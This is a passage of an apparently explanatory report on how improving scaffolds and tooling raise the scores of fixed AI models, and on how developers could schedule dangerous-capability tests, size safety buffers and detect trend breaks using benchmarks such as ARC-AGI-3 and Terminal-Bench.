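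Testing more often does not reduce the sampling error in each test. On a test of 100 tasks, a model scoring 30% needs an allowance of about 0.36 in log-odds for sampling error alone at 95% confidence, which is as much as METR's scaffolds gained in a year. Frequent testing on a small set of tasks therefore gives less protection than you would expect from the schedule.

Frequent tests may also be less thorough. In October 2024, after finishing one set of tests three days late, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. The European code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, which is nearly a third of a three-month cycle.

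Rushing a test can cancel the benefit of testing sooner. AISI's two weeks of work on its cyberattack scaffold added nearly 10 percentage points. Near 50%, that is about 0.4 in log-odds, or three months of progress at a rate of 1.6 a year. A developer who skipped those two weeks to test every three months might gain no real protection over one who tested properly every six months.

A six-month schedule can also allow gaps longer than six months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the October 2024 policy promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, and to run a full assessment if either had happened. A firm deadline would make the interval in the formula much easier to define.

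### Tests triggered by new tooling

Retesting whenever tooling changes would catch a sudden gain that scheduled tests might miss for months. It works best for changes the developer makes itself, because the developer can test the improved version before anyone outside the company has it. Under the European code, a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument has to complete a new risk assessment before releasing the change.

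Outside tooling is harder to track. Qwen Code alone had 35 releases within a few months, so a full evaluation after every release of every popular scaffold would be impractical. The European code allows lighter tests at points a company defines in advance, such as a change in inference compute or in the tools available to a model. A developer could run a small, fixed set of tasks on important new scaffolds and follow up with a full evaluation only if scores rise noticeably.

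A triggered test shortens the period the forecast must cover, but a forecast is still needed because even a quick test starts after someone has released the scaffold. If running the test and restricting access take a month, the buffer must cover that month and any earlier period when people were using the scaffold privately.

### Testing with more resources than later users

Evaluators can try to anticipate next year's gains by giving the model more help than its users are likely to have. They can fine-tune it, remove its refusals, test it in many scaffolds and allow far more tokens than normal. If the model still fails, users with less help are less likely to succeed soon.

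Anthropic's 2023 definition of a dangerous model used part of this idea. A model qualified if it could reach the dangerous level with post-training techniques that cost less than 1% of what its original training cost. These included the best fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts Anthropic knew of at the time, but not techniques invented later.

Under the European code, evaluators should match the skill of likely attackers and the scaffolds that customers are expected to use, but they don't have to exceed either. Even matching them could take a large team. In its goals for protecting model weights, the code describes one kind of attacker as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. If such a group spent three months eliciting a stolen model's abilities, a test team would need about 30 equally skilled people to match that effort in 20 business days.

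An advantage in token budget can also disappear quickly. In its 2024 experiment, METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, intending this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Its agents had stopped improving by that point. In Vals AI's more recent runs, Claude Opus 4.5 used about twice that budget on an average SWE-bench task. Allowing a hundred times more tokens than a current agent uses might protect against larger budgets, but it would not show the effect of a tool that doesn't exist yet.

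For a model that stays on the developer's computers, it is probably best to combine these methods. Generous testing reduces the gain left for others to find, regular tests limit how long a forecast has to hold, and triggered tests catch some of the sudden improvements in between. The buffer then has to cover only the gains that could occur before the developer can respond. This works only if the developer can restrict or withdraw the model.

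### Weights that nobody can recall

The European code lists withdrawal and recall among the steps a company may need to take. A recall can stop new downloads from the company, but it can't remove copies that others have already downloaded or stolen.

The formula then has no natural end date, so at any steady rate above zero, a model eventually crosses any threshold below 100%. A yearly rate therefore can't show that an open model will remain safe. For that, a developer needs evidence that the total gain from future tooling has a limit, and that this limit is too small to take the model past the threshold.

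Fine-tuning makes the claim even harder to support. Anthropic warned in 2023 that if it released the weights of a model at its next risk level, the model might be unable to pass the required safety tests, because users could easily remove the safeguards.

A developer has more options before release. The European code suggests that a company may at first give access only to approved users and keep the weights private. The developer could then observe how much outside tooling improves the model while still being able to restrict access. This waiting period may reveal a rapid early rise like EPAM's before the release becomes irreversible, though it can't rule out later gains. After that, retests can still give others reason to strengthen their defences, but the developer can't regain control.

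## What would show that the trend has broken

A safety buffer only works if the rate of improvement stays close to the forecast. If the rate changes, a buffer that was large enough one quarter may be too small the next. The table describes four ways a trend for fixed models could break or appear to break.

| Break | What happens to the scores | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Jump from a new kind of tool or context management | They step up once, then return to the old slope | On the same day and budget, the new scaffold beats the old one on several different tests |
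| Faster slope because AI systems design scaffolds | The gains grow from quarter to quarter | The same spending on automated design buys a larger gain with each new generation of AI designers |
| Flattening because models no longer need scaffolds | Newer models gain less than older ones did at the same age | The gap in log-odds between a minimal scaffold and the best one shrinks, on tests with room to improve |
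| False break from a changed test, budget or scoring rule | They step up or down, or bend | The score of an unchanged model in an unchanged scaffold moves too |

It is hard to tell from one model's scores whether the gains from better tooling are flattening. The scores may level off because they are near the test's maximum, or because builders have moved on to other models, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fixed model's weights don't change, so only a comparison across generations can show whether models are coming to need scaffolds less.

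### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores from one day

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard scaffold, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in a scaffold called the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000.

In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward notes it has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work instead of redoing it.

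A bigger budget doesn't explain the adapter's higher score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that both scaffolds solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard scaffold.

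The 37-point gap measures the difference between two scaffolds, not growth over time. Both were available on the same day, so Astra's best available score was 99.9% from the start. If ARC Prize had published the adapter score three months later, Astra's record would have shown a 37-point rise in a quarter, even if nobody had improved any tooling in that time.

News coverage also compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had published this comparison itself, pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. The two scores differ by 92 points. When both models use the standard scaffold, the gap is 55 points, and changing Astra's scaffold adds the other 37.

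Sol is a better example of a fixed model whose score jumped. It scored 38.3% in July when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and compaction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The size of the gain is uncertain, because 38.3% is almost five times the 7.8% score, but the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a tripling. The two scores may not be directly comparable.

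Part of Sol's gain also came from keeping its reasoning, which the official scaffold had discarded after every action. Anyone using OpenAI's API could already have turned on the two settings, so the official score understated what users could do with the model. A forecaster should treat at least some of the rise as a correction to the first test rather than progress in tooling.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to all users, as long as developers report the settings and the cost. He rules out scaffolds that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. This is a sensible rule for comparing models, but safety testing also has to cover specialised scaffolds, because an attacker can build one for a particular target.

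A tester could check whether retained reasoning and compaction produced a general jump in performance by running Sol with and without them on other kinds of long task. A gain on ARC-AGI-3 alone wouldn't show this. For example, the instruction that made an agent stop and report its difficulties raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 but barely changed them on Terminal-Bench.

### Scaffolds designed by AI systems

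If AI systems design scaffolds, an old model could improve whenever a developer releases a better designer. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, tested how much the designer matters by having 11 designers write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini without changing its weights. The 11 include each reasoning setting of Claude Opus 4.7 as a separate designer. The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people know, believe and want.

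Each builder received instructions, an example of how to call GPT-5.4-mini, and 195 questions with answers. It could write a scaffold, test it on those questions, study the mistakes and revise it. Builders typically did this about five times. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions without further help from the builder.

| Scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini | Average score | Gain in log-odds |
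|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | |
| Built by GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1% | 0.81 |
| Built by Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 71.1% | 0.95 |
| Built by Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 85.6% | 1.83 |
| Built by GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 1.99 |
| Designed by people | 93.9% | 2.78 |

GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold of its own outscored the larger GPT-5.4 without one, which scored 61.9%. Better builders raised scores much more, as a steeper trend would require. But the scaffold designed by people still scored highest, so the experiment doesn't show that AI systems can raise performance beyond what human builders can reach.

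Each of these gains is also a single step. The slope would be steeper only if successive generations of builders kept adding more to the same model's performance. Testing that would take several rounds with the same model and search budget.

In the best single run, which scored 91.2%, ordinary code answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5 had worked out rules for those questions and written them into the scaffold. Much of the gain therefore reflects GPT-5.5's ability to write rules as code, rather than an ability GPT-5.4-mini already had.

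How long faster improvement could last depends on who builds the scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that fixed weights eventually impose a ceiling on the scores a model can reach in any scaffold it can build itself. If that ceiling is 70% and the model scores 40% today, future gains can total at most 30 points, and faster improvement would only bring the model to the ceiling sooner. But a stronger builder can put its own solutions into the scaffold, so that ceiling doesn't apply to the scaffolds it builds.

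*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested automated design on more practical work. Claude Opus 4.5 revised GPT-5 mini's prompts, tools and memory using records of its successes and failures. GPT-5 mini then averaged 66.2% across 13 test sets in software engineering, data science, mathematics and everyday digital tasks, compared with 60.6% for the best competing method.

The lead was much smaller in software engineering than in some other areas. It was about two tasks out of 211 on one set of coding tasks and one out of 55 on the other. On tasks using NumPy, a numerical programming library, it was six percentage points. When GPT-5 mini replaced Opus as the designer, its scaffolds did not beat human designs in most areas. This agrees with Qian and colleagues' finding that the designer's ability matters a great deal.

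Hao and colleagues also argue that existing scaffolds leave room for improvement. They compared five human-designed, open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite. Together, the five solved 184 problems, while the best one solved 147. The 37 extra problems suggest that no single scaffold brought out everything GPT-4o could do.

However, Hao and colleagues don't show how many problems the best scaffold would have solved in five attempts. Rerunning one scaffold changed some outcomes in Liu and Han's tests, so repeated attempts might account for many of the 37. A user would also need a way to tell which of the five answers was correct.

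### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

The scaffolds in Qian and colleagues' study worked almost as well on the hidden questions as on the builders' sample, where the best score was about 2 points higher on average. But all the questions came from the same four benchmarks, and 54 of the 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini handled each benchmark separately. The study therefore shows that the gains carried over to new questions of a familiar kind, but it is weaker evidence that they would carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

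*ReCreate* tested a somewhat wider transfer. Its mathematics scaffold was developed on problems from a 2024 competition and tested on a different collection, where it solved 92.7% of the algebra problems, compared with 87.1% for the best competing method. On AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, the scaffold was built from development tasks, and the tests included a separate set of harder ones. GPT-5 mini scored 40.3% on the harder set, compared with 36.9% for the best competing method.

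Both studies gave the builder sample tasks from the area it had to improve, along with a way to check the answers, so automated design should help most where builders can get similar practice. Capture-the-flag exercises offer this because a program can check whether the agent found the hidden string. Automated design may add less to long, varied attacks with no easy way to test for success.

Gains may also be smaller for stronger models. With the same five builders, average scores rose by 26.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 11.0 for the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini also gained less in log-odds (0.75 versus 1.15), so its higher starting score doesn't explain the whole difference.

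Almost all of Gemini's gain came from one benchmark. In nine of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, its average score was lower with a scaffold than without one. A flattening trend would produce this pattern, but the two models come from different companies. To show a flattening over time, researchers would need to test successive generations of models with scaffolds of comparable quality.

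### Noise as large as a quarter's progress

Most coding agents work in containers, isolated environments with their own limits on memory and processing power. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model in the same scaffold on all of Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six settings that differed only in these limits. Under the strictest setting, the system shut down any container that exceeded the recommended resources. The most generous setting had no cap.

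The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than in the strictest setting. Fewer crashes explain part of this, as infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. But tripling the limits removed most of the crashes without clearly changing the success rate. Above that level, extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software libraries.

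Near a 50% success rate, a 6-point gain is about 0.24 in log-odds, roughly what better tooling would add in three months at a rate of 1 log-odds unit a year. A team that moved its tests to larger machines could therefore mistake that gain for progress in tooling. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

Automated design adds another source of noise, because the same builder can write scaffolds of different quality on different runs. In Qian and colleagues' repeated builds, the standard deviation averaged 3.6 percentage points, or about 0.2 in log-odds. In the least consistent setting, the best and worst builds differed by 20 points. The largest differences came from scaffolds that relied on code to answer questions, where one mistake in a rule could affect a whole benchmark.

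A sudden rise on one benchmark, even a large one, is poor evidence that the trend has broken, because single scores are less stable than averages over many tests. When Hao and colleagues changed the randomness of the designer's output, GPT-5 mini's score on one set of machine-learning tasks varied between 41% and 51%, while its average over all 13 sets varied only between 65.0% and 65.7%.

### How long a doubled slope stays hidden

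Suppose a team tests one model every quarter. It fits a line to n scores from before a suspected break and another to n scores from after it. If each score has random noise with a standard deviation of s in log-odds, the standard error of the difference between the two yearly slopes is:

SE = 4s√(24 / (n(n² − 1)))

If the slope doubles, it rises by b, the old yearly rate. The team has about an 80% chance of detecting this change at the 5% significance level when b is at least 2.8 times SE. The table shows how many measurements that takes after the break, with an equal number before it, and the score that a model starting at 30% would have reached by then.

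| Old rate, in log-odds per year | With noise of 0.1 | With noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 7 measurements over 18 months; 56% | 10 measurements over 27 months; 68% |
| 1.0 | 4 measurements over 9 months; 66% | 6 measurements over 15 months; 84% |
| 1.6 | 3 measurements over 6 months; 68% | 4 measurements over 9 months; 83% |

If the danger threshold is 50%, the model would cross it in all six cases before the team could show that the slope had doubled. A developer should therefore act when the latest score, with an allowance for error, comes too close to the threshold, rather than wait for statistical proof of a new trend.

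Real delays could be longer, because the calculation assumes that the team knows the size of the noise and the date of the break, and that tooling improves smoothly. Useful scaffolds arrive irregularly, so a few good releases close together could look like a faster slope, and a quiet period could hide a real increase in the slope.

A single jump is easier to detect, but it still has to be large. If the noise is 0.1, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 0.4 beyond expected growth between two consecutive quarters, enough to take a model from 30% to 39%. With noise of 0.2, the rise would have to be twice as large, enough to take the model from 30% to 49%. Running the old and new scaffolds together on the same machines would remove differences in infrastructure, and repeated runs would reduce the remaining noise.

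### A frozen panel of older models

A better monitoring system would retest a panel of older models every quarter. It could begin with eight open-weight models of different ages and abilities. The team would also have to preserve the software that runs the models, because changing it can affect the output even when the weights stay the same.

Each quarter, every model would attempt the same private tasks in three kinds of scaffold:

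- a minimal scaffold that never changes
- the best scaffold from the previous quarter
- the best current scaffolds, including one produced by automated search with a fixed budget

If scores in the unchanged minimal scaffold move by more than the usual noise, something about the test has probably changed. If they don't, and the current scaffolds outscore last quarter's, that would be evidence of better tooling. Running the automated search with both last year's AI designer and the newest one would show whether better designers are speeding up the gains. The team could also add new models each year and compare their gains with those of older models at the same age, to see whether the gains are flattening.

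The tasks should cover several kinds of work and leave plenty of room for scores to improve. Scaffold builders could practise on a separate set of similar tasks, but some task types should have no practice set, to test whether gains carry over. Every comparison would use equal token budgets. If the team had to change a scoring rule, it could rescore saved runs under the new rule instead of joining two incompatible series.

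Anthropic recommends specifying both the computing resources guaranteed to a container and a higher limit at which the system stops it. The gap between them should be large enough to prevent accidental crashes but too small to noticeably change the score. Anthropic also suggests testing at several times and on several days, because its researchers have seen success rates vary with the time of day, though they haven't formally measured this.

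Averaging results from eight models would make a change in their shared trend easier to detect. If each model's noise is 0.2 and independent of the others', the noise in the average is about 0.07. Detecting a doubling of the slow 0.36 rate would then take five measurements over 12 months, instead of ten over 27. By then, a model that started at 30% would have reached about 47%, just below the threshold. But averaging doesn't remove errors that affect every model, such as those caused by a change of servers, and it can hide a jump in only one model's performance.

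More comparisons also produce more false alarms. Running eight models on four tests each quarter gives 128 comparisons a year, and about six of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The team should confirm any apparent break with fresh runs, and take precautions in the meantime if a model might already have crossed a danger threshold.

This would be expensive, because testing eight models in three scaffolds on 200 tasks, with three attempts at each, would take 14,400 runs every quarter at a single token budget. A team could save money by running the full panel twice a year and testing a smaller set of tasks in between, but it would then take longer to detect small changes.

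Existing projects cover parts of this design. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes its ladder of scaffolds but doesn't run the experiment. Ben Sghaier and colleagues' Qwen Code series follows only one model, and METR changed its task suite when it remeasured older models. A developer or government institute could also be running a full panel without publishing the results.
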